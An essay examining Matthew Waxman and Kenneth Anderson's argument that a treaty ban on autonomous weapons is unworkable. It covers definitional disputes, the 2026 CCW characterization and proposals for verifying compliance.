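# Matthew Waxman's argument that a ban on autonomous weapons is unworkable

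## What Waxman argued, and the ban he argued against

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A few already exist, mostly to shoot down missiles. The American Patriot and Phalanx systems and Israel's Iron Dome can fire by themselves while an operator watches and can override them. Campaigners have asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons by treaty since 2009, and states have discussed the weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus.

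Matthew Waxman, a professor at Columbia Law School who had held senior policy posts in the US State Department, the Defense Department and the National Security Council, was an early critic of the proposed ban. He wrote with Kenneth Anderson, a law professor at American University, and once also with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. Because they wrote together, it is hard to say which parts of the argument are Waxman's own.

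### The two documents of November 2012

On 19 November 2012 the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2012) released *Losing Humanity: The Case Against Killer Robots*, a 50-page report produced with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The two organisations asked states to ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons preemptively, before the weapons came into general use. They also asked states to review, rather than ban, technologies and components that could lead to such weapons.

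In this debate, a human is "in the loop" if they must approve each attack, "on the loop" if they can only veto it, and "out of the loop" if they have no real part in it. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if humans were out of the loop, or if they were nominally on the loop but supervised too loosely to realistically step in. In April 2013 a coalition of organisations took up the demand for a ban as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. By the following year it had about 50 members in some two dozen countries, according to Goose in *The Need for a Preemptive Prohibition on Fully Autonomous Weapons*.

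Two days after *Losing Humanity* appeared, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, its first general policy on autonomy in weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the Department defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further input from a human operator. The definition expressly included weapons that operators can override. A missile-defence battery with an attentive operator could therefore meet the Pentagon's definition but fall outside the ban that Human Rights Watch wanted. Waxman and his co-authors adopted the Pentagon's definition. *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* describes it as widely used in the international debate, which had no agreed definition.

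The Department wanted to reduce the chance that a malfunction, coding error or enemy cyberattack would make a weapon fire on an unintended target. It required designs that leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not intend to prohibit anything.

That phrase remains in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text on 25 January 2023. Under the 2023 version, most new autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against incoming attacks are exempt. The definition barely changed, though the wording in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) has "an operator" where the older text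 had "a human operator". On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Department 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) discussed the definitions in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

### The texts

Waxman and his co-authors set out their case in six texts over five years.

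- *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), by Anderson and Waxman, came out of a task force on national security law at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. The authors posted a footnoted draft in April 2012, and the magazine *Policy Review* published the essay that December. Anderson and Waxman explained in announcing it that robot soldiers would reach the battlefield sooner or later, so lawyers should ask now how to regulate them.
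- *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which the same two authors published through Hoover in April 2013, is a longer reworking with the subtitle "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". Its occasion was the Human Rights Watch campaign.
- Two opinion pieces followed in autumn 2013, one in the *Wall Street Journal* and the other The New Republic's *Don't Ban Armed Robots in the U.S*. The second appeared in the week that a group of computing scientists joined the call for a ban, and it put the case to general readers.
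- "Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2014), with Reisner, was part of a US Naval War College forum on the subject. It went through the legal requirements in detail and asked how international standards might develop.
- *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law* (2017), a chapter by Anderson and Waxman in an Oxford handbook on law and technology, surveys the whole debate after the first CCW meetings.

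The first essay appeared seven months before *Losing Humanity*, so it cannot have been a reply to it. Its footnotes cite earlier calls for a ban from two groups. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and philosophers, had been campaigning for a treaty since 2009. Article 36, a British organisation, demanded a ban on 5 March 2012, arguing that autonomous weapons, like landmines, kill by responding automatically to a signal. The essay gave these calls only a few paragraphs. In an April 2013 post on the blog Opinio Juris, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson said that the first essay was mainly about how the Pentagon should make policy, and that the Hoover essay turned to the ban. But the first essay had already made the main objections to a treaty in April 2012, before the campaign had a name.

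### The law that already applies

Much of the dispute is over whether the existing laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, are enough. These laws govern conduct in armed conflict, and three of their requirements matter here.

Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants from civilians, and military objects from civilian ones. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. No formula exists for that comparison. Anderson and Waxman call it "apples and oranges", and note that some military lawyers reason from earlier cases. In a weapons review, a state determines whether the law would prohibit the use of its own new weapon in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to conduct these reviews. The United States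 never joined the protocol but conducts them too.

Human Rights Watch thought fully autonomous weapons would fail these tests as a class. It wrote that they "would appear to be incapable of abiding by key principles" of the law, a passage Anderson and Waxman quoted in order to reject. The two lawyers argued that legality depends on the particular weapon and where an army uses it. Distinction is hardly a problem in a fight between aircraft over open ocean, where there are no civilians, but it may be impossible for any machine in a crowded city. They admitted that programming proportionality was far off, since engineers would have to attach values to people and objects, estimate probabilities and decide how confident the machine must be before it fires. But an army could avoid the problem with a cruder rule, such as forbidding the weapon to fire if it detects any human within a set distance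 of the target. A weapon with that restriction might be lawful even if it couldn't judge proportionality. This seems right, but it applies only to weapons for nearly empty battlefields, which were never the campaign's main worry.

### Two claims against a ban

The texts combine a practical objection to a ban with an ethical one, often in the same sentence. In 2012 Anderson and Waxman called prohibitory treaties "unworkable as well as ethically questionable". A year later they worded the ethical objection as "normatively dubious, indeed wrong".

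These are separate claims. A treaty might fail even though everyone would be better off if states obeyed it, or states might obey it and it might still do harm. The claims are slightly in tension, because a ban that nobody obeys deprives nobody of useful technology. They are most compatible if scrupulous states would obey a ban and unscrupulous ones would not, which is roughly what the authors expected. In The New Republic, they warned that a treaty would give an advantage to those most inclined to abuse the weapons.

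The claim that a ban would not work rests on four practical reasons: no clear line separates automated from autonomous weapons, compliance is hard to verify, the technology also has civilian uses, and the military powers that matter most would not join or comply. The claim that a ban would be wrong does not depend on these reasons. The following sections discuss whether a ban would work.

The argument starts from the failings of human soldiers, who shoot the wrong people because they are frightened, exhausted or vengeful, or because they cannot see well enough. A machine has no life to protect, and an army can accept its loss. Anderson and Waxman thought that in some settings more automation might mean fewer mistaken targets, better estimates of harm to bystanders and less force in each attack. In the 2017 chapter they added that striking a target sooner after identifying it leaves less chance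 for civilians to wander in. Their example was Libya in 2011. NATO asked the United States for drones there because its crewed aircraft were reportedly too slow, and could not stay overhead long enough, to hit moving vehicles accurately in towns. Human pilots controlled those drones, so the episode supports the case for speed and endurance but is not evidence about machines choosing targets.

Anderson and Waxman also made a moral argument. They held that the laws of war exist to protect people and that human virtue on the battlefield is valuable as a means to that end, so if a machine protects people more reliably, the fact that it is a machine is no objection. They warned that if development were banned, "future generations will not even be aware of the potential benefits", and wrote that supporters of a ban must accept responsibility for that risk. By the autumn of 2013 they were calling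 it "morally wrong not to seek such gains". In 2017 they argued more generally that legal standards should stay neutral between human and machine and judge each by its effects.

The benefits that Waxman and his co-author listed were hypothetical, as they acknowledged. In 2017 they wrote that no existing weapon could assess whether someone was a civilian as part of its own targeting decision, and they cited the roboticist Ronald Arkin's view that lawful machine targeting was a hypothesis to test. Their argument also has a gap, because many of the benefits, such as better detection of bystanders, do not require removing the human. The Hoover essay itself raises the possibility that such tools are fit only for proposing targets to a human who makes the final judgment, and the ban that Human Rights Watch sought would have allowed that. Under the ban, civilians would therefore lose only whatever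 extra protection came from removing the human's approval as well. That protection is likely to be greatest where speed decides the outcome, as in missile defence, and much less certain in a street full of people.

Human Rights Watch replied with both factual and moral objections. Its factual objections were that these weapons would lack the human qualities, above all compassion, that check the killing of civilians, and that the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for the harm would weaken the law's power to deter. Anderson and Waxman answered that emotion drives atrocities as well as mercy. They also said the law works mainly by binding a whole side in a war, through its planning and rules of engagement, so insisting on an individual to prosecute could mean giving up real reductions in harm. They had good reason not to accept that machines could *never* comply with the law, since decades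 of research cannot support a prediction about all future technology. But the same uncertainty applies to their own hopes, and neither side had test results.

Better machines would not answer the moral objection. In a later report to the CCW states, written for their November 2018 meeting, Human Rights Watch based its case for a ban on human dignity, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The last two phrases come from an old clause in the laws of war that protects people where no specific treaty rule applies. On this view, a machine that kills someone, combatant or civilian, violates that person's dignity however accurate it is. Anderson and Waxman granted that there was "something of genuine moral concern" here, but thought that a clear reduction in deaths must at some point outweigh dignity. The disagreement is over whether only effects matter, which no weapons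 test could settle.

### The proposed alternative

Although they opposed a ban, Anderson and Waxman agreed entirely that autonomous weapons needed regulation, and wrote in *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a 2013 Lawfare blog post, that the question was how to regulate them. They wanted the US government to begin by setting itself strict standards based on distinction and proportionality. It would apply them through weapons review from the research stage onward, because a review held after the money has been spent tends to become a justification. The government would publish its standards and procedures and share test results with allies, but not publicly. It would then bring the standards to informal talks with NATO members, Asian allies and other states that were building such weapons. One model was the Tallinn Manual, in which experts convened by a NATO-affiliated centre worked out how existing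 law applies to cyber warfare. Export controls might follow, and by 2017 Anderson and Waxman allowed that a treaty might too. The plan depends heavily on governments keeping to standards that they are free to rewrite. A week after the 2026 order to update Directive 3000.09, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what safeguards would remain if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

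## No clear line between automated and autonomous weapons

The first practical reason against a ban is that weapons become autonomous gradually. Engineers transfer functions from humans to the machine one at a time, often to gain speed, and no single step clearly turns an automated weapon into an autonomous one. A treaty has to specify what it prohibits, so states would have to agree on where to draw the line, and Waxman and his co-authors expected that they never would.

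A military could move step by step toward autonomous weapons without intending to. Anderson and Waxman gave the example of a future fighter aircraft that turns and reacts too fast for detailed human control. Its weapons would have to fire just as fast to be useful against similar aircraft. Because fighters also attack targets on the ground, the automation might carry over to those attacks without anyone deciding that a machine should choose ground targets.

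### The scout robot

The co-authors' main example is a small armed robot that scouts ahead of peacekeepers or infantry in a town where snipers may be hiding. The example first appears in the 2012 essay and returns, with changes, in the later texts. The table gives the result at each stage under two definitions from November 2012, the Pentagon's and the one in *Losing Humanity*.

| Stage | What the robot does | Pentagon definition | *Losing Humanity* definition |
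|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks for the signatures of enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire | Not autonomous | Not fully autonomous |
| 2 | Fires unless the operator vetoes the attack | Autonomous | Depends on whether the operator can realistically step in |
| 3 | Fires alone, but asks permission if it expects civilian harm above a set level | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |
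| 4 | Works with its radio link cut | Autonomous | Fully autonomous |

At stage 1 a human selects every target, which makes the robot "semi-autonomous" in the Pentagon's terms. Even then, the human can contribute little to the decision. In a footnote, Anderson and Waxman recalled that the semi-automated Aegis naval defence system misidentified an Iranian airliner. The crew relied on that identification and shot the aircraft down.

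The definitions disagree only at stage 2, where the classification under *Losing Humanity* depends on timing. If the robot waits half a minute before firing, the operator perhaps has a real chance to step in, but if it returns a sniper's fire within a second, the operator has no practical chance to use the veto. The same machine could therefore fall inside or outside the ban depending on how its timer is set.

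At stage 3, added in 2013, the robot still attacks without human approval whenever it expects little civilian harm, so it is autonomous under both definitions, even though this stage seems to restore some human control. At stage 4, the army cuts the link to the robot because an enemy could jam or hack it, so nobody can step in.

The Pentagon's definition, which Waxman and his co-authors adopted, is awkward for this argument because it draws a line at the point where a weapon no longer needs a human's approval to fire. Part of the trouble is that they used "autonomy" in two senses. In the 2012 and 2013 texts, automation means carrying out pre-programmed actions in a well-defined setting, and autonomy means generating actions to suit a changing one. This distinction is about how adaptable the machine is, which is a matter of degree, probably with no natural break. The Pentagon's definition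 depends on whether a human takes part. A robot that has lost its link to its operator and shoots at anything on a fixed list of signatures is autonomous in the Pentagon's sense but arguably only automated in the other. A treaty could use the Pentagon's sense and ignore adaptability.

### How the reason changed

In 2012 Anderson and Waxman wrote that agreement on what counts as a prohibited autonomous weapon would be "unattainable", and they kept the sentence almost unchanged in 2013. In a footnote to the 2012 essay, they argued that the conventions on chemical and biological weapons were poor models. Those treaties work largely because everyone already understands what the forbidden weapon is, so they only have to manage ingredients that also have lawful uses. A treaty on autonomous weapons would first have to define what it banned, while the technology kept changing.

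In their 2013 Hoover essay, Anderson and Waxman conceded that a fully autonomous weapon is "easy to define in the abstract". They expected difficulty in particular cases, mostly in deciding whether the operator had a robust enough role. A weapon its makers consider automated might be autonomous in effect, because the operators lack training or because the task is beyond any human.

By 2014 several formulas for a ban had been proposed, and Anderson, Reisner and Waxman (2014) argued in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that none of them contained a bright line. They asked whether a treaty that forbids machines to make lethal decisions would let a machine fire at a tank, the real source of the threat, when there is a soldier inside. The question is fair, but it is weak evidence that drafting will fail, since one sentence in the treaty could answer it either way.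 They settled a similar question themselves. A landmine goes off without any human decision, so it might count as autonomous, but they excluded it by reading "select" as choosing among targets, not mere triggering.

Anderson and Waxman made this argument most carefully in their 2017 chapter. They now argued that autonomy is a continuum that depends on the machine and its operator together. The relevant factors are how many weapons one person oversees, how well trained that person is, what orders they have, and how fast the rest of the vehicle or aircraft runs. They called the result "an unstable dividing line" and proposed to assess each system case by case. They no longer wrote that agreement was unattainable, only that a treaty pushed through too quickly would very likely fail.

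This version accounts better for the scout robot. An operator watching one robot and an operator watching forty may have the same veto button, so a description of the button will not show which of them is really in control.

### Meaningful human control

Supporters of a ban answered that if the difficulty lies in the human role, regulation should focus on that role. Article 36, a British organisation, argued in a November 2013 memorandum to CCW delegates that lethal decisions should require "meaningful human control". Anderson and colleagues reported that the idea became a major theme of the CCW's 2014 meeting. It sets a minimum level of human control rather than a limit on the machine's autonomy, so states would not need to identify the moment at which a weapon becomes autonomous. At every stage of the scout robot's development, they could ask whether people still had enough control over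 a particular use of force.

Much then depends on the word "meaningful". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025 from the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems, is one attempt to define such a standard. It uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, according to the draft, states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out on its own. They should also ensure that the weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without a human, and that someone can switch it off in time or it disables itself. Engineers can build in these restrictions and commanders can order them, though the draft gives no numbers.

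Anderson and Waxman's first objection to meaningful human control, in 2017, was that people liked the phrase because it was ambiguous. The United States could accept it and declare that its weapons already had the proper amount of control, while the campaign would read it to mean that no truly autonomous weapon could ever comply. They added that some states might endorse it in bad faith.

Later events partly support their argument. In September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said it was ready to accept the experts' final report on the understanding that its references to human control and judgment created no new legal standard. In Turkey's view, those references also did not require constant direct control. A state that reads the text this way has agreed to very little. But negotiation can start from a loose phrase, and the December draft's limits on time, area and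 targets are much less ambiguous than "meaningful".

In their second objection, they applied their general view that the law should judge humans and machines alike by their effects. They argued that the core principles of the laws of war already work that way, whereas a requirement of human control prescribes a means of attack.

This somewhat overstates how far the law is concerned only with effects. The same chapter explains that the law judges a commander's precautions by the information available at the time, not by hindsight, and that is a judgment about how a person decided. Waxman could reply that such duties exist because of their effects, and that a duty of human control would be pointless if it led to more civilian deaths. That is a serious reply, but it bears on whether a ban would be wise, not on whether states could draw the line.

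### Whether a vague boundary defeats a rule

Even if the boundary stays vague, a ban wouldn't necessarily fail, because the laws of war are full of vague rules that armies still apply. Proportionality, for example, has no formula, yet Anderson and Waxman's own alternative to a ban relies on it, and they thought people could still recognise gross violations. A ban might work in the same way. A scout robot hunting through a crowded town with its link cut is a clear case, whatever one thinks about stage 2.

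States have also dealt with continuous quantities by picking a number. The Hoover essay mentions the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned certain munitions weighing less than 400 grams, an arbitrary limit. A treaty could likewise set a minimum time for a veto, or a maximum time for which a weapon may search for targets unsupervised. But autonomy is harder to measure than weight, and a veto period that made sense for a weapon used in a street would be too long for one defending against an incoming missile.

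The Pentagon has to draw a line to decide which new weapons go to senior officials for approval. Anderson and Waxman's own proposal also requires one. They wanted weapons reviews to give "special scrutiny" to systems that select and engage targets autonomously, and reviewers would first have to identify those systems.

The co-authors could answer that a ban needs a sharper boundary than these other rules do. Commanders judge proportionality for a particular attack in its circumstances, but a ban applies to a kind of weapon, and a state needs to know whether that weapon will be legal before it pays for years of development. Its rivals will also be tempted to build weapons that are only just permitted. Anderson and colleagues warned of this when they called a ban "relatively easy to circumvent", partly because an army could switch a supervised weapon to unsupervised use. Pentagon officials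 who are unsure about a borderline system can send it for review anyway and lose some time, but two hostile states have no common authority to resolve the doubt.

That answer shows that a vague ban would be weaker than a precise one and lead to more disputes. Vagueness would make a ban unworkable only if most of the weapons that matter were close to the line between automated and autonomous. Missile defence systems may be close to it, because a human supervises them but has only seconds to act. A weapon that an army sends into a town to find people by itself is much less likely to be a borderline case.

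### The ban on blinding lasers

States have drawn a similar line before. A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans blinding laser weapons, and Anderson and colleagues called it the leading example of a ban on an advanced weapon that no one had yet deployed. Armies also use lasers for tasks such as measuring distance, and some of those lasers can damage eyes, so the protocol defines the banned weapon by its purpose. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if that is only one of their combat functions, but not a rangefinder that happens to injure someone's eyes.

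So a treaty can separate devices that share most of their technology by what they are designed to do, but this works badly for autonomous weapons. Blinding is a purpose that a designer either has or does not have, while autonomy is a means to some other purpose, such as stopping missiles or finding snipers. A state could say that it had designed nearly any system for supervised use.

Anderson and Waxman attributed much of the laser ban's success to military officers' resistance to blinding as a way of fighting. Pentagon lawyers also rejected blinding lasers in the 1990s. Soldiers do not see autonomy that way, and they already depend on it in missile defence.

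### The definition of September 2026

The Group of Governmental Experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons considered defining autonomous weapons by purpose and decided against it. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), and the report includes what diplomats call a "characterization" of the weapons. The group's December draft characterized such a weapon as a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Shortly before the adoption, the United Nations transcript shows, the Dutch chair stated for the record that the newer version depends on what a system "is capable of", not on its designed purpose or primary function.

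A test of capability deals with one of the difficulties the co-authors raise. It covers any weapon that can complete an attack by itself, even if an operator normally supervises it, so the definition does not depend on how attentive that operator is. The test is broad enough that it would presumably cover Patriot and Iron Dome too, though the December draft leaves room to exclude certain types of system later. It also creates a new borderline case, a weapon that could fire by itself only after a software change.

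States argued over the wording until the last week, as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session, records. The main disputes were these:

- **Targets that humans choose in advance.** One sentence excludes systems that attack a "specific group of targets" determined by people, which covers some fire-and-forget weapons. Ireland, Brazil and Pakistan were concerned about it. Ireland called it a loophole, because the longer a weapon travels and searches, the less the operator's original assessment is worth. Bangladesh, Panama and others preferred "group of specific targets", so that a human would have to pick each one. The chair kept the first wording but recorded that it means a group such as a particular formation that the attackers have identified. If the machine itself picks targets from a general category, the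 weapon is still covered. The scout robot, with its list of weapon signatures, would be too.
- **The word "lethal".** South Korea wanted the definition to mention lethal force or causing death. Panama objected that the term "lethal" has no basis in the laws of war, which also protect people from injury and protect civilian objects. The December draft covers weapons even when they only injure people or destroy objects. This is close to the problem of the crewed tank, and states were still arguing about it twelve years later.
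- **Designed purpose.** Ireland opposed adding the words "designed to", which it thought would create another loophole.

Ireland also said that trying to agree on a watertight definition before negotiations was futile. The Stop Killer Robots campaign called the characterisation in an earlier draft sufficient for the experts' work and recommended that states save further discussion of a definition for treaty negotiations.

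The adoption counts against the 2012 prediction, but less than it first appears to. Anderson and Waxman wrote that states would not agree on what constitutes a *prohibited* autonomous weapon. The 2026 text identifies the weapons under discussion, and most of them would remain legal. The December draft prohibits weapons that no one could use in compliance with the existing laws of war, and uses whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate and limit as those laws require. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) describes the restrictions in the final report in similar terms, and complains that Russia and the United States, among others, weakened the text. These restrictions are close to what Anderson and Waxman wanted all along, which was to judge each weapon by existing law. States could accept a broad definition partly because it had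 so little effect on which weapons would be prohibited. They have not agreed on which autonomous weapons to prohibit beyond those already illegal under existing law.

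## Verifying compliance when the technology is dual-use

Even if states agreed on which weapons to prohibit, each would need to know whether the others were complying, and Waxman and his co-authors doubted that they could find out. In the 2012 and 2013 texts, they express this doubt in little more than a clause about the "failure and defection" that trouble all such treaties. Anderson and colleagues made the full argument in 2014.

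Waxman argued that a highly automated weapon with a human override has basically the same architecture as an autonomous one, so a state that can build the supervised version can probably reprogram it to work without the supervisor. How much control the operator really has also varies, so observers would find the two kinds of weapon "virtually indistinguishable" unless they knew a lot about how an army used them in particular operations. He concluded that a ban would be easy to circumvent and "very difficult to enforce".

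### Two sentry guns

Anderson and Waxman mentioned a sentry robot that South Korea had deployed along its border with the North. At that point it only alerted human operators, who decided whether to fire. Two such guns from the same factory could differ only in a software setting. One might fire only after a guard presses a button, while the other fires as soon as its software classifies someone as an intruder.

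An inspector who examined the two guns would find identical barrels, cameras and computers. Both might also have a cable running to a guard post with a console and a button. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, a post for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, explained that if a weapon has neither a cockpit nor a link to a remote operator, an inspector can reasonably infer that its makers meant it to work alone. But the presence of a link does not show that the weapon needs one.

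An inspector could not tell by looking at a gun whether it waits for a person to press a button before firing. Reading the software might settle the question, but states are unlikely to allow that, and programmers can disguise or encrypt their code. Even a correct finding would be reliable only until the next software update. Outside researchers already have this problem with the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun. They cannot easily tell how much of the targeting its users leave to the machine.

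Gun A can also become autonomous in practice, without any change to its software, if one guard has to supervise too many guns. In the invented figures below, each gun raises one alert an hour on a quiet night and four a minute during an attack, and a single guard must decide on every alert. The time for each decision is the interval between one gun's alerts divided by the number of guns.

| Guns per guard | Time per decision, quiet night | Time per decision, attack |
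|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 minutes | 15 seconds |
| 5 | 12 minutes | 3 seconds |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1.5 seconds |
| 40 | 90 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

An inspector who visited a ten-gun post on a quiet night would see a guard taking time to consider each alert, but during an attack the same guard could do little except keep pressing the button.

Anderson and colleagues added that the difference between the two kinds of weapon "might not matter very much in practice", because human operators perform so unevenly. This somewhat weakens their case, because a state gains little by cheating if removing the guard changes little. If removing the guard changes a lot, the cheating should show in combat, since the guns might fire within a fraction of a second or keep firing after the enemy has cut the cable. But that evidence would appear only once the shooting had started, and the state could still claim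 a guard had pressed the button.

### Cars, care robots and drones

In 2012, Anderson and Waxman rejected the view that robotic weapons would spread much more slowly, or not at all, if the United States stopped pursuing them. They considered this almost certainly wrong because the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, and drone aircraft and driverless cars were going to spread anyway. They also pointed to robots that look after elderly people at home and must decide when to take emergency action. They wrote that designing such a decision is "not so very different" from designing a decision to fire.

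A robot that detects falls and an autonomous weapon share the same overall structure, since both take in sensor data, classify what they detect and act if it meets some condition. But a robot trained to recognise a fall cannot recognise a tank. To turn it into a weapon, someone would still have to collect the images, connect the software to a weapon and test the result. The dual-use argument also shows only that one country's restraint would achieve little, whereas under a treaty many countries would abstain together.

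Anderson and Waxman suggested in passing in 2013 that dual-use technology makes it easier to cheat on a treaty. They did not elaborate there, but the reasons are fairly clear. A state has an innocent explanation for owning nearly every component and employing nearly every engineer. It can also build up the civilian technology openly and decide later whether to cheat. By 2014 Anderson and Waxman were stressing that private industry was advancing artificial intelligence and robotics regardless of military demand.

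The war in Ukraine shows how little equipment the military version may need. Pilots fly many of the cheap drones there using video from an onboard camera, and jamming often cuts the link shortly before the drone reaches its target. Manufacturers have therefore added small computers that keep the drone on course towards a target the pilot has already picked. Because a human picks the target, these drones are still semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Making one find its own target would probably require mostly software changes, which nobody could detect by looking at the drone.

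In their 2017 chapter, Anderson and Waxman no longer used dual-use technology as an objection to a ban, and they dropped the argument about verification. They mentioned dual-use technology only to explain why automation spreads, writing that if private cars come to drive themselves, it would be "inconceivable" for armies not to adopt the same technology. They still worried that some states would endorse meaningful human control while secretly developing autonomous weapons, so they had probably not become more optimistic about detecting violations.

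### The comparison with chemical and biological weapons

States have banned chemical weapons even though these also come from dual-use ingredients. In their 2012 footnote, Anderson and Waxman attribute this to agreement on what the forbidden weapon is. By their account, then, dual-use technology alone does not make a ban unworkable.

The footnote is about defining the weapon, but the contrast is just as strong for inspection. A shell full of nerve agent is clear evidence of a violation, and a laboratory can confirm what is in it. But to an inspector, gun B looks exactly like gun A, which is legal. A state would also need plants and storage sites for a chemical arsenal, while it could load new software onto a thousand guns within days.

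Biological weapons fit the contrast less well. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection body, yet Anderson and Waxman counted it among the reasonably effective weapons treaties. It also shows the danger of doing without verification, because the Soviet Union secretly ran a large biological weapons programme for years after joining. Most parties can comply with a treaty even if it fails to restrain one of the states that the others fear most.

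### Checking the decision instead of the weapon

Some supporters of a ban accepted most of the technical argument. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, agreed that turning a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". The two physicists, who wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, also thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option. They proposed to check something else: whether a human had ordered a particular attack. Sauer (2013), in *ICRAC Working Paper Series launched*, introduced the technical part as a first conceptual sketch. It would work roughly like this:

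1. The operator and the responsible commander each have a physical key containing an identity code. The weapon does not operate without the keys.
2. The operator's console records the video and data that the operator sees, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The state keeps this material. The part just before and during the order to fire becomes the official record of the attack.
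3. A sealed device on the console stores the time of the order and a "hash" of the record, which is a short code calculated from it. If anyone later alters even one bit of the record, the code no longer matches. Gubrud and Altmann called the device a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be public.
4. The console transmits the hash and the time to another glass box on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fires.
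5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically to check the boxes and copy the stored codes. The codes reveal nothing about tactics or targets.
6. If there is enough evidence to suspect that a weapon attacked on its own, the organisation asks the state for its record of that attack.

The final check has two parts. Inspectors hash the record the state hands over and compare the result with the stored hash of the original, to confirm that the record is unaltered. They also confirm that the order came before the weapon fired. Gun A would pass, but Gun B would fail because its record would contain a shot with no order before it.

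The record would also show how long the guard had looked at the screen. Inspectors could then see whether a guard had approved forty attacks in a minute, which they could not learn from the gun itself. This answers Anderson and colleagues' objection that an observer cannot classify a weapon without knowing how an army uses it, because the scheme is designed to supply that knowledge.

Gubrud and Altmann's proposal has serious weaknesses, some of which they acknowledged. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the console sealed it, but the record may have been false from the start. A state could stage the video or have a machine send the command. Gubrud and Altmann admitted that proving a command came from a particular person is difficult, and claimed only that their evidence would be hard to forge.

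The scheme also doesn't cover weapons that a state fails to register. Gubrud and Altmann relied partly on national intelligence to find those, and argued that a powerful autonomous weapon would need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. That seems right for a large swarm designed to attack warships, but it is less convincing for gun B, because almost every test of gun A would also serve as a test of gun B.

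Combat would make verification harder. Inspectors cannot tour a front line, and a state that claims to have lost its records under bombardment may be telling the truth. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its glass box, leaving only the one on the console. The scheme also needs a working link between console and weapon, but jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. Supporters of a ban would accept this limitation, but it gives armies a strong motive to cheat.

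The most serious problem is that a state could comply throughout peacetime, then remove the boxes and change the software when war begins. Other arms treaties carry a similar risk, but rebuilding an arsenal may give a state's rivals some warning, while a software change might give them none. Gubrud and Altmann thought their measures were sufficient for weapons aimed at people and at military targets without strategic importance. They said states might need stronger measures for strategic weapons, but left those for later.

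In the 2014 post, written with Altmann, Gubrud accepted that it might be impractical to verify a ban on autonomous weapons "as such". But he thought states might well be able to verify a requirement of human control over each use of force. He and Altmann also suggested a quota of random checks on the records, along with inspections of the places where states develop, test, make and store nearly autonomous weapons. They expected the risk of exposure to deter cheating. It probably would deter a state that cared about its reputation and expected the treaty to outlast the war, but a state fighting for survival would have less reason to fear exposure.

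### Bans with little or no inspection

Other supporters of a ban put less weight on technical verification. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) replied to 16 objections, including the fear that a ban on development would obstruct useful civilian research. It said the ban would cover research only if the technology could be used *exclusively* for fully autonomous weapons, or if the developers explicitly intended it for them. The ban would not affect self-driving cars or remotely controlled armed drones.

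Limiting the ban to technology that is useful only for autonomous weapons, or intended for them, deals with the worry about civilian research but makes violations harder to prove. Hardly any technology is useful only for autonomous weapons, so most cases would depend on intent, and a state can describe its intentions however it likes. The rule would still have some effect. Human Rights Watch pointed out that it would forbid governments to contract specifically for such weapons, and contracts involve companies, budgets and employees who may disclose the work.

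Human Rights Watch also argued that a ban is easier to enforce than regulation. If the law allows autonomous weapons only in certain places or for certain purposes, outsiders have to judge every use against those conditions. Under a ban, any use is illegal, so outsiders would not have to decide whether the circumstances permitted an attack. They would still have to establish that the weapon had acted autonomously, which Anderson and colleagues thought outsiders could not observe.

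The organisation's broader reply was that weapons bans have worked before. As proof, it cited the number of parties to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers, and their general compliance. Gubrud and Altmann addressed verification more directly, pointing out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers, although none has compliance measures. For landmines and cluster munitions, a monitoring body run by non-governmental organisations does much of the checking.

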